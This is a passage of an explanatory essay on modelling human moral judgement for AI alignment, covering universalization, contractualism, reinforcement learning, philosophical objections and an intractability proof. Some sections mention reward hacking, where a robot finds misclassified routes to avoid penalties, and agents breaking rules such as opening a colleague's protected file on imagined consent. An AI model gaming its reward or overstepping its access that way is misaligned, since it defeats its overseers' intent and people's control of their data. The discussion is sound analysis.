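P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

where n is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, and U(n) is everyone's total welfare if n people do it. The parameter τ (tau) sets how strongly welfare affects the judgement, and β (beta) is a general leaning towards disapproval.

In the main experiment, 20 people are fishing at a lake when a more powerful hook becomes available. A couple of people could use it harmlessly, but the fish would die out if more than seven did. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. In one version the others are not interested, and in the other they would all like to use it but hold back to protect the fish. John's act has the same effect in both, so a model based on actual outcomes predicts no difference. About 600 of the 1,000 participants recruited passed the comprehension checks. Of these,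 76% accepted John's act when nobody else was interested, and 44% did when everyone was.

A second experiment, with 250 people, tested whether participants were just copying the other fishers' restraint. This time the fishers always refused the hook out of loyalty to traditional methods. Acceptance was 93% when the hook could not harm the fish stock however many people used it, but 51% when it could, so the possible damage mattered as well as the neighbours' example. In a third experiment, John ran tour boats and would lose nothing if the fish died. People judged him similarly, so they were not thinking only of whether his own plan would backfire.

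However, the model describes only some people. When 350 participants judged John's act at six levels of interest, 55% always accepted it, 18% never did, and 27% changed their answers. Levine and colleagues fitted the model to that last group. It fitted better when it used other people's estimates of the harm than when it used an idealised version of the figures in the story (609 against 621, where lower is better). This supports universalization as an account of how the 27% think, but does not measure how well the model predicts people's judgements in general.

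In a related study, children aged 4 to 11 were also more accepting when nobody else was interested, based on their answers to the first story they heard. But 79% of those who heard both versions gave the same answer to each.

A program that universalizes also needs a way to choose which rule to apply to everyone. John's act fits "anyone may use the hook", but it also fits "anyone called John may use the hook", which would do no harm if everyone followed it. People pick the sensible rule without effort, and Levine and colleagues leave open how people do this.

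### When people may skip a queue

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, applied these ideas to the familiar rule against skipping a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each read cases set in a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, from a total of 25. At the deli, one customer had dropped a spoon, another urgently needed sugar because of diabetes, and another had questions about a catering order. Participants said whether each person could skip the queue. They also rated how skipping would affect that person and the people waiting, and how everyone would be affected if all those in the same situation did it.

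Awad and colleagues represented the results as a network with three layers: the facts of the case, people's estimates of the consequences, and the verdict. A direct link from the facts to the verdict represents quick rule-following, and a path through the estimates represents slower thought. For example, people judged skipping the queue differently at the airport than at the deli or the bathroom, which may reflect a quick rule about airports. People's estimates of what would happen if everyone skipped the queue correlated most strongly with the verdict. The benefit to the person skipping did not appear to matter.

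The rule "you may skip if you don't want the main service" did not explain the answers, because people were often divided about a case. But Awad and colleagues give no figure for how well their network predicts individual verdicts. They tested only whether its parts were related. Comparing every pair of cases on seven ratings takes 2,100 tests, and about 105 would pass the usual 5% threshold even if there were no real differences.

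The intention and universalization models can give opposite verdicts on whether someone may skip a queue. Suppose ten people are waiting at a deli and a customer wants to go to the front to ask a quick question. Asking now instead of waiting for a lull saves the customer five minutes. The cashier can answer three questions while sandwiches are toasting without delaying anyone, but each further question delays all ten people by a minute. These numbers are invented.

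If n people each ask a question, the total time saved is 5n minutes when n is at most three and 5n − 10(n − 3) minutes when n is larger. Two questions therefore save 10 minutes, while ten questions lose 20 minutes. This example uses τ = 0.1 and β = 0 in the universalization model, and a 0.05 probability that the customer means harm in the intention model. L is 0 because no lives are at stake.

| Customers who would like to ask | Customers who actually ask | Universalization model | Intention model |
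|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% acceptable | 78% acceptable |
| 10 | 1 | 12% acceptable | 78% acceptable |

The models agree when few people have questions. When ten do, the intention model still classes the act as acceptable, because this customer wants an answer and would ask whether or not it delayed anyone. The universalization model classes it as wrong because of what would happen if the other nine felt free to ask too. A model based only on the actual effect would also give the same answer in both cases, since the question saves five minutes and harms nobody.

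Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (2023) gives evidence on which kind of model is closer to how people think about queues. Participants watched clips of a simple video game in which eight characters queue to collect water and one leaves the line. In one clip, the character slips into a narrow path ahead of the others. The path would have jammed if everyone had done this, and participants judged it wrong even though it raised the group's overall welfare, made the outcome more equal and harmed others only a little.

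To model universalization, the researchers simulated what would happen on each of 39 maps if every character headed straight for the water. They combined the results with four measures of what actually happened to predict the average verdict of 49 people. The predictions correlated with the verdicts at 0.89, compared with 0.84 without universalization. Actual overall welfare alone reached 0.73, and universalization alone reached 0.65. Universalization improved the predictions, but most of the fit came from actual outcomes. Judging by each person's answers, 64% of participants seemed to use universalization, far more than in the fishing study.

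One weakness is that each simulated character treats the others as fixed obstacles, while real people anticipate one another and step aside. *How do People Universalize?* builds on this work by comparing characters that plan by rules of thumb with characters that search further ahead, and by varying how deeply the characters reason about each other.

### Rules as cheap agreements

People seem to use rules, outcomes and universalization at different times. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation of how they choose, and recommends the same approach for AI. *Contractualism* is the view that the right thing to do is what everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Reaching agreement is slow, and even simulating a negotiation takes effort, so people often use easier methods that usually lead to a similar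 result. On this account, a rule such as "don't touch other people's property" is a stored answer from earlier bargaining. It works well in ordinary cases but poorly in unusual ones.

Levine and colleagues measure the value of an arrangement by multiplying everyone's gains from it, a method from the mathematician John Nash. If two people gain 2 each, the product is 4. If one gains 5 and the other 0.5, the product is only 2.5, although the total gain is larger. The measure therefore favours arrangements that benefit everyone. It makes sense only when nobody loses, since losses of 3 and 2 would multiply to a gain of 6.

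The machine then chooses the method of deciding, m, with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains under m) − (cost of using m)

Suppose that following a rule leads to a product of 3 and takes 0.1 units of effort, while simulating a negotiation leads to a product of 4 and takes 2 units. Subtracting the effort gives the rule a score of 2.9 and the negotiation a score of 2, so the rule is the better choice. If the stakes were higher and both products were ten times as large, the negotiation would be better, with a score of 38 against 29.9. A machine that chose this way would follow rules in routine matters and think harder about important ones.

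A machine that modelled human moral judgement could also recognise when a rule no longer serves its purpose. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. and a New Year's Eve party that all the neighbours have been invited to and have agreed to. A police officer who did not know this would reasonably stop the party, but a machine that had this information would recognise that the people the rule protects had waived it.

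To test the idea, they wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might meet. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague whom nobody can reach. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and simulating a negotiation give the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, everyone benefits if the agent breaks the rule. They tested four language models with four prompts each, telling the model to give a plain verdict, reason from rules, simulate a negotiation, or choose between the last two methods.

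Reasoning from rules used little text and worked well on easy cases but badly on hard ones. Simulated negotiation was almost always right but used the most text. Letting the model choose fell between the two in accuracy and length, and helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. Giving only a verdict used the least text and was still reasonably accurate, though less so on hard cases.

The researchers decided the correct answers themselves, based on the agreement they thought the parties would reach, so it is unsurprising that telling a model to simulate that agreement led to the same answers. The experiment shows that models can follow the method and adjust their effort, but not that the public would agree with the verdicts. The cases also do not represent the full range of situations that real agents meet. A machine that breaks rules when it expects people to consent can also misjudge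 what they would consent to. For example, opening a colleague's protected file based on an imagined negotiation is safe only if the machine judges the colleague's wishes well.

### Moral cognition as reinforcement learning

The models described so far produce moral verdicts, but the philosopher Julia Haas is more interested in how an agent comes to value fairness. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test* (2020), she argues that reinforcement learning can help explain human moral cognition. If so, the same principles could be built into a machine, and translating human norms into a form it can use would be easier than people had thought. Her approach is closer to Byrnes's than to Mikhail's, though she starts from how people learn values and Byrnes starts from innate drives.

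In *Moral Gridworlds*, Haas proposes a set of simple simulated environments in which programs learn to respond to moral situations. A gridworld is a small board on which a program moves from square to square and collects rewards. In her main example, the program learns to balance making money against treating others fairly, as people do in economists' experiments. In a typical experiment, one player offers another a share of some money, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. People often refuse offers they consider unfair, which a player who cared only about money would not do.

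Haas aims for a machine that could pass a moral Turing test, where its moral behaviour would be hard to tell from a person's. Legg and Hutter's complaint about the original test applies here too. A machine might fail because it was fairer than people, or pass by copying their favouritism.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman had already linked moral judgement to two kinds of reinforcement learning. *Model-free* learning attaches a value to an act because of past rewards and punishments, which could explain why hitting someone feels wrong even when it would do good. *Model-based* learning predicts an act's consequences, so it suits weighing good effects against bad ones. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, questions whether model-free learning can account for people's rule-like judgements. It can explain only some judgements in any case,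 because people also condemn acts that they have never performed or seen anyone punish. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, Haas also argues that if minds work by assigning values, researchers should reconsider the assumption that machines cannot have moral cognition. The article notes that whether to build such machines is a different question.

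Haas later worked on an experiment with simulated agents at Google DeepMind. Reinecke, Kunesch and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a morally motivated agent should keep helping even as helping requires more sacrifice. They trained reinforcement-learning agents with different reward functions and increased the sacrifice required to help. Agents whose rewards took others' interests into account were less sensitive to this increase than more self-interested ones.

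This is a better test than asking an agent for its opinion, because the agent has to give something up. But the result mostly reflects the reward the designers chose. An agent that gets 5 points for helping will stop when it would lose more than 5 by helping, and raising the reward to 50 would make it look more devoted without changing how it thinks. A selfish agent might also keep helping at a large loss if it expected a large favour in return. To distinguish it from an agent that cares about others, researchers would also have to remove the prospect of repayment.

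### From a model to a working system

In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) place methods for building morality into machines on a scale from explicit rules to learning. Rules written by programmers are easy to inspect but miss cases and can conflict. Learning from examples or feedback is more flexible but comes with no guarantees. Tennant and colleagues favour combinations in which people state a principle and the machine learns how to apply it. A model of human moral judgement could supply the principle at four points.

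The first is the reward. A delivery robot might get 10 points for each parcel and lose points whenever the universalization model classified its route as wrong. The difficulty is *reward hacking*, in which a system finds ways to score well that its designers did not intend. The robot would learn to avoid the penalty, including by finding wrong routes that the model misclassified as acceptable. An error that matters little in a psychology experiment could matter a lot once a capable system was searching for it.

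Developers could also use the models to produce training material. Levine and colleagues suggest training language models on examples of contractualist reasoning, or having several AI systems argue on behalf of the different people affected and asking a human committee to accept or reject the outcome. The trained model might then reason the same way about new cases. But Tennant and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may only put a "safety wrapper" around a model and leave its underlying tendencies unchanged.

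A third use is to check a system's proposed actions before it carries them out. A separate program could block any action that the model classified as unacceptable. The designers would need to decide what happens when every option, including doing nothing, breaks a rule. In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", a robot puts its human colleagues in danger by circling a pool of selenium, because its orders to fetch some and its law of self-preservation balance each other. Tennant and colleagues cite an experiment in which real robots with ethical rules got stuck in a similar way.

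The least demanding use of the model is to evaluate AI systems. Researchers can give a system the fishing story, vary the number of interested people, and see whether its answers change as people's do. An imperfect model can still be useful because the AI is not trained against it. The test measures only resemblance to human judgement, so a system that differs from people could have better or worse judgement than they do.

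Companies already use some simpler methods related to these ideas. Levine and colleagues point out that training on human feedback resembles judging by precedent, since the system learns to treat new cases like the ones people have already rated. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. In deliberative alignment, developers train a model to reason about written policies before it answers. These methods use rules and examples that people have written or approved, but they do not contain Mikhail's grammar, an intention model with fitted weights or a calculation of everyone's gains.

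The cognitive models remain laboratory work. Universalization has gone furthest towards use in AI. Levine and colleagues cite promising results from prompting AI agents with it when they share a limited resource like the fishers' lake. Their own 2025 experiment also changed only the prompts, without training a new system.

The John Templeton Foundation describes a project that aims to learn "algorithmic moral grammars" from individual people. The researchers are collecting audio diaries, questionnaires about values, and decisions in hundreds of detailed dilemmas. They want to predict what each person will choose and identify the reasoning behind it, then apply the same analysis to language models. They hope to use differences between a model's reasoning and people's to decide what to correct in training.

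## Objections to using human moral psychology as the target

Researchers who copy the drives behind human morality and those who model human moral judgments both take human moral psychology as the target. Some critics doubt that anyone can reproduce it accurately, and others think it is the wrong target.

### Morality without rules

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody can write down what a good person knows as a set of rules. A kind person, for example, usually avoids upsetting others, but sometimes a person's right to do something matters more than the upset it causes someone else, so kindness also requires a sense of fairness. Since any moral consideration can arise alongside any other, McDowell argued, nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all. He thought that however subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would sometimes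 seem wrong even to the person who wrote them.

McDowell also denied that good judgement consists of weighing reasons. In his view, when courage requires someone to stay and face a danger, a brave person stops counting the danger as a reason to leave, rather than finding that the reasons for staying outweigh it. Kleiman-Weiner's intention model, by contrast, adds a score for intention to a score for lives saved, so both always count towards the judgement. A programmer could add a switch that turns one score off, but would then have to specify when to use it.

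Jonathan Dancy went further and questioned whether any consideration always counts the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this view with a funny remark. Its humour is often a reason to make it, but may be no reason if the remark is offensive, and is sometimes a reason to keep quiet. Defenders of moral principles reply that such changes may themselves follow rules. They also argue that nobody could judge new situations reliably unless a limited number of considerations interacted in regular ways. Some of Dancy's allies answer that moral skill is less reliable than that and can fail in completely new circumstances. That would be a problem for copying the skill into a machine, because advanced AI is likely to create such circumstances.

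In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that computers cannot exercise moral judgement. A computer follows instructions that programmers have spelled out, they argued, and nobody can spell out moral judgement. They meant this argument to cover all future AI. They accepted that autonomous weapons might make fewer factual mistakes than soldiers.

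The obvious reply is that modern AI systems learn from examples rather than explicit rules. Networks learn to recognise cats this way, although nobody can write a rule for that either. Delphi, a program released in 2021, learned from 1.75 million human judgements about everyday situations. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save one's child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please one's child as wrong. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small changes of context confused Delphi less than they confused earlier models.

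Large language models pick up moral distinctions without a special set of moral examples. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can read moral categories off a model's internal activity, although the models tend to adapt their justifications to who the user appears to be. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), participants compared moral reasoning by people and by language models on 12 short stories. None of the models did significantly worse than the people on any of five aspects of reasoning, and GPT-4o did better on four of them. The participants judged which answers seemed better, so a persuasive style may have helped.

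Dancy suggested that neural networks could show how someone might classify cases without principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses simple networks trained on moral cases to question this. The engineering reply does not depend on whether Dancy was right, because a network may learn whatever hidden rules moral judgement has, or learn to judge from examples as people do if there are none.

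Groff and Symons (2023) argue in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that learning from examples is not enough, because what Aristotle called practical wisdom is by definition neither following rules nor generalising from cases. Their argument may show that a machine cannot have Aristotle's kind of virtue, but a machine without it could still give good verdicts.

A more practical worry is that a machine's agreement with people on familiar moral cases is weak evidence that it will agree with them on strange ones. In an example of Wittgenstein's that McDowell uses, someone told to keep adding 2 does so correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that this is the same thing. No finite list of correct answers rules this out. People rarely diverge from one another in this way, perhaps because they share so many reactions and interests, but a machine may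 not share them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) compared people's and language models' judgements on 500 moral questions. The models often reached the same verdict as the majority of people while giving different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping.

### From what people think to what is right

Even if a machine learned to judge exactly as people do, its model of human judgement would contain only facts about what people think. David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that facts about what is do not by themselves settle what ought to be.

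The psychologist Joshua Greene tried to draw moral conclusions from brain science. In the "footbridge" version of the trolley story, the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people reject pushing him, although most accept diverting the trolley in the side-track story. In 2001 Greene and colleagues reported that dilemmas involving close-up harm produced more activity in brain areas linked to emotion. Greene later argued that people object to pushing because physical force triggers an emotional alarm. He concluded that people should rely less on such reactions and more on consequences, because killing by hand is morally no different from killing with a switch.

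Selim Berker replied in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009) that the brain scans add nothing to Greene's argument. The argument depends on the claim that physical force makes no moral difference, which brain scans cannot establish. Anyone who accepts that claim already has a reason to distrust the reaction, whichever part of the brain produces it. People who think force does matter morally can look at the same scans and conclude that emotion helps people notice something important.

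The evolutionary origin of human values is another reason to doubt them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example about a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true (one species does grow wild there), but the person no longer has grounds for holding it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* compare natural selection to the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Dale and Saad consider the arguments that target all values the least plausible. Others have narrower targets, such as the desire for retribution or the tendency to favour one's own species.

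Dale and Saad question whether human preferences are the right target, since humanity includes "sociopaths and sadists" and has a poor moral record. They also think the right target may depend on what a system can do. It may be fine to give a personal assistant its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user, but a system that could shape the whole future should not depend on one person's whims.

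The best reply is that a machine may need only an accurate description of what people care about. An interpreter has to understand what a speaker means without deciding whether it is true. In the same way, a machine meant to help people has to know what would count as help. Berker's criticism does not apply to this use of psychology, because nobody is using the description to prove that the values are correct. If there is no moral truth independent of human attitudes, as many philosophers believe, the description may also be the best available starting point for deciding what the machine should do.

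However, the decision to serve what people care about is itself a moral one, and psychological findings cannot settle it. Debunking arguments also still matter under this reply, as Dale and Saad point out, because many people want their values to respond to evidence. Someone who learned that their dislike of foreigners was a leftover from ancient tribal conflict might want a machine to ignore that dislike. To serve this person well, the machine would have to evaluate the argument about where the dislike came from.

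A capable machine might also apply debunking arguments to its own values. If its developers kept such arguments out of its training, it could meet them after release and change its values then. If they trained it to give up tribal biases, it might overgeneralize and stop valuing ties to friends and family too. Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They imagine a test in which three versions of a model, each with a different moral theory, are told that the belief that early death is bad has a suspicious evolutionary origin. The three then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. The parliament passes the test if at least one version votes against the killing. But versions of the same model may share the same blind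 spots, and Dale and Saad admit that doing nothing when members disagree would work badly in tasks such as driving on a motorway.

### Whose moral psychology

Even a purely descriptive account of human moral psychology has to specify whose moral judgments it describes. The largest survey of moral disagreement is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, for instance two elderly pedestrians or one child. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In most places people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

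The strength of these preferences varied by country. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan and Indonesia, and the Southern one consisted largely of Latin American countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. In the Southern cluster, people had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women over men. The participants were volunteers with internet access, so the results do not represent whole populations, but a car that followed the average answer would suit some countries better than others.

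Individuals are not consistent either. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, criticise a proposal for software that would learn a person's moral principles and advise them accordingly. They argue that most people have no stable set of principles for it to learn, because their judgements shift with experience, the wording of a question, and details such as whether a harm involves physical contact. Principles also conflict in everyday life. For example, a user might tell the software to favour minority-owned businesses when it also has a built-in rule against racial discrimination. Liu and colleagues regard this flexibility as a useful part of human thinking, so it would be a mistake for designers to remove it.

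Averaging hides both kinds of variation. If 60% of people would swerve and 40% would not, a machine that always follows the majority will swerve every time. Language models already do something like this. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, larger models come close to people's overall preferences in the Moral Machine dilemmas but exaggerate them, making them almost all-or-nothing.

Developers who don't consider whose values to use still end up using some group's values. Most of the judgements that Delphi learned from came from educated Americans. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT models with those of people around the world. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70.

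Those who still want a single target can look for a core that people share. Awad and colleagues (2020) reported the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries to three trolley stories. Levels of approval varied between countries, but in every country people were most willing to sacrifice one person in the side-track story, less willing in the loop-track story and least willing in the footbridge story. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues (2019) examined ethnographic records from 60 societies for attitudes to seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting property. The attitude was favourable in 961 of 962 cases.

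This is good evidence for a shared core, but that core may be too thin to guide a machine. People everywhere admire fairness but disagree about what is fair. Someone also has to decide how to combine the shared values when they conflict. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a different way to find common ground, an *overlapping consensus*, in which people keep their different moral outlooks but agree, each for their own reasons, on principles for a particular purpose. For AI, this would mean negotiating principles instead of searching for a universal psychology, and psychologists could help predict what people would accept.

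### How reliable the science is

Psychologists have had trouble repeating published results. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, reported on its attempt to repeat 100 published studies. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large on average. The success rate was about 50% in cognitive psychology and 25% in social psychology, which covers much of what an engineer would want to know about human values.

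Errors of this kind compound when a design depends on several findings. If a design works only when five independent findings are all true, and each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 17%. At 36% each, it is below 1%. A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was wrong, but an engineer would be unwise to build on that finding.

Findings about morality have a mixed replication record. In a 2008 experiment, people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat when they had the chance, whereas others did. About two dozen laboratories repeated the experiment in 2018 and found no such benefit. Experimental philosophy, which often deals with moral judgement, has done better. Florian Cova and colleagues repeated 40 of its studies, and about 70% replicated. In a study of 45 countries, Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) found that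 using physical force makes a sacrifice seem less acceptable, and the effect appeared in all three Moral Machine clusters. The basic trolley results therefore look fairly reliable. The mathematical models built on such results have been tested less, and mostly by overlapping research teams.

Repeating experiments may not resolve disagreements about what the results mean. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, give the example of emotions. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that emotions come from ancient brain programs that humans share with other mammals. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks the brain constructs them, largely from concepts people learn from others, and she questions the methods behind much of the older evidence. If Panksepp is right, engineers following Byrnes's proposal may be able to find an innate circuit for an emotion and copy its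 design. If Barrett is right, there may be no such circuit, and a machine would have to acquire the emotion through something like a human upbringing.

Sarma and colleagues propose that researchers identify the key findings about human values and try to replicate them before anyone relies on them to design AI. Replication would start with "linchpin" results, on which many other conclusions depend. Researchers would nominate studies on an open, wiki-style site and debate them until they agreed on priorities. For theoretical disputes such as the one about emotions, Sarma and colleagues suggest workshops and special journal issues. They deliberately left the plan open-ended, including who would coordinate it.

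They would also use psychology in a way that could survive some mistakes. It would supply an AI's first guess about what people value, and the AI would improve the guess by watching what people choose. With a better first guess, the AI needs fewer examples and makes fewer harmful mistakes while learning. A wrong finding would slow the AI down, but the AI could correct it if it stayed uncertain enough to notice contrary evidence. If the same error were built into a fixed reward function, it could last as long as the machine does. Unreliable science is therefore a stronger argument against building in specific drives than against using psychology as a guide.

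### Copying the worst of human nature

An accurate copy of human nature would include its worst parts. In the early 1970s Henri Tajfel and colleagues divided British schoolboys into two groups, supposedly according to their taste in paintings, and asked them to share out money among other boys. Many accepted less for their own group to widen its lead over the other. Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001) let people pay to destroy one another's winnings in a game, and nearly two-thirds did. In experiments by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015), leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense.

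These games involved small sums, but history has many examples with higher stakes. A powerful machine with the same tendencies could do far more harm.

Engineers could try to copy only some human traits, as Byrnes plans to do by leaving out the hostile drives, but good and bad traits may have common roots. Favouring one's own group leads to both prejudice and loyalty, and Curry's list of behaviour that people approve of includes helping one's group and deferring to superiors. Removing all partiality might produce a machine that did not value friendship.

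Modelling people's judgements avoids some of this, since people condemn cruelty and corruption far more consistently than they avoid them. A model of what people approve of would therefore behave better than a model of what they do, but it would still pick up biases in their judgements. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that people pay less attention to causes and intentions when blaming an outsider than when blaming a member of their own group. Designers could correct for such biases, but they would have to decide which features of human judgement are biases, and they cannot work that out from a description of human judgement.

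In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (2024), Dietrich, Fields and colleagues reject the aim of replicating people. They point out that there are already plenty of humans, who have failed for generations to solve many ethical and political problems, so it is unclear why anyone would want an artificial version with the same limitations. They would rather build AI that makes up for people's weaknesses.

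They also argue that replicating human psychology would wrong the machine. Something with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death. People should not create such a being out of curiosity, any more than they should have a baby because they are bored, and creating one to do unpleasant work would amount to making a slave. This argument holds only if the machine would really feel its distress, which is disputed. Even then, it counts against giving machines human drives but has little force against a program that only predicts moral verdicts.

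The machines that Dietrich and colleagues want would still have a psychology of a sort. They would be team players, motivated to cooperate, able to understand other minds and willing to ask for help. They would need to know a lot about human moral psychology to understand their partners. Their designers would still face Byrnes's problem of producing the motive to cooperate. The designers would also have to decide what the machines should do when their human team wanted something terrible, since a perfect team player would help.

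### Cannot, should not or not yet

Only the argument that morality has no rules implies that encoding human moral psychology is impossible, and that argument is much stronger against hand-written principles than against learning from examples. The instability that Liu and colleagues describe makes encoding harder, because a person's values may change before anyone can record them.

Developers have three reasons not to encode human moral psychology in a machine, at least not without choosing what to keep: people's moral views can be wrong, they differ between cultures, and human nature has a darker side. Better engineering makes these objections more pressing, since a more accurate copy would reproduce prejudices more faithfully. The objections are much weaker when the machine uses psychology only as information about the people it deals with.

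The replication problem mostly means that it is too early to use human moral psychology as the target, and more research could fix that. The dispute about emotions might be more serious for Byrnes, because if Barrett is right, some of the innate circuits he wants to copy may not exist.

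## Whether a human mind can be copied without being understood

Reverse-engineering human nature depends on a science of the mind that is still incomplete and often unreliable. Imitation (training a machine on records of human behaviour) and emulation (running a copy of a scanned brain) would avoid the need for that science, because engineers would not have to work out why people feel shame or forgive a white lie.

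### A proof that imitation is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offered a proof that training a machine to behave like a person is *intractable*, meaning that as situations become more complex, the time and data required grow too quickly for any computer to keep up.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. The data contain no mistakes, and the engineer can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Each record pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it. A situation is a string of n binary digits, so a larger n allows more complicated situations. The engineer draws these records at random from a distribution D and has to find an algorithm A, with a program no longer than K, such that

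Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s. The left side is the probability that the machine does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the score from choosing at random, and ε(n) is a margin above that. If a person might show 2 of 100 possible behaviours, random choice scores 2%, and a machine that scored 3% could pass. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than something like 1/n or 1/n². The engineer may also fail most of the time, as long as the probability of success, δ(n), doesn't shrink too quickly either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem *AI-by-Learning*.

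They compare it with a problem from theoretical computer science that has nothing to do with people. In *Perfect-vs-Chance*, each example is a string x of n binary digits with a label y, which is 0 or 1. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

1. Some efficient program M, no longer than k, always gives the right label: Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
2. No program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss: Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c) for every such M, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

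The task is to determine from examples which of the two cases is true. The cases are very different, but a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that telling them apart is intractable. Like most such results, the proof depends on widely believed but unproven assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly.

Now suppose that a fast learning method L could solve AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as well:

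1. Give L the labelled strings as if they were records of human behaviour, with x as the situation, y as the behaviour and K = k. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 1/2.
2. Run L many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
3. If the best program does clearly better than 1/2, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does better than chance.

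Suppose, for illustration, that n is 100, ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n, and c is 1/2. If a perfect program exists, each run of L has at least a 1% chance of producing a program that is right at least 51% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 500 runs succeeds is over 99%. If no good program exists, nothing L produces can be right more than about 50.1% of the time. Testing each program on a million fresh examples is enough to tell the two cases apart. These steps are all fairly quick, so L cannot exist, because it would provide a fast solution to a problem that has none.

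Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a coherent part of one such as language or reasoning. They call today's systems "decoys" and predict that rigorous tests will always expose them. They argue that building the parts separately would not help, because a quick way to build and join the parts would also be a quick way to build the whole.

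### The gap in the proof

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found the flaw within weeks. He explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the letter D stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr Ingenia's task, but can be any distribution in the proof, including the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance.

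A machine that imitates people only has to learn from human data, which are full of regularities. People who play chess nearly always follow the rules, for example, so a learner can ignore most conceivable moves. There would be no contradiction if L learned human behaviour well by exploiting such regularities, yet failed completely on the strings it receives in the first step of the proof.

The proof does work if L has to succeed "regardless of the distribution", which is how the paper's appendix defines the task. But then it concerns a machine that can learn any pattern from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns cannot be learned. Guerzhoy also points out that the same steps would apply to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If photographs replace situations and labels replace behaviours, the proof implies that no machine can learn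 to classify the photographs in a realistic time, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012.

These objections are decisive against the proof as it stands. To repair it, someone would first need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. They would also have to account for *inductive bias*, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others, because a method with the right bias might quickly learn what a blind search would never find. Alternatively, they could look for some part of human behaviour that no machine could learn. For instance, people can encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But nobody would call a machine unlike a human for failing at that, so the unlearnable part would have to matter.

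Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their minds. *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's 2026 announcement of an article they wrote, quotes van Rooij as saying that AI companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, whatever resources they use. The article treats the theorem as established and does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection, which appeared that year in the same journal as the proof.

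Experience also counts against their conclusion. The theorem's standard is extremely low, since a machine only has to do slightly better than chance at producing something a person might do. Random typing almost never produces a sentence that a person might say, but a language model does so nearly every time. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that language models stop resembling people in complicated situations. That may be true, but it needs testing, because the theorem doesn't prove it.

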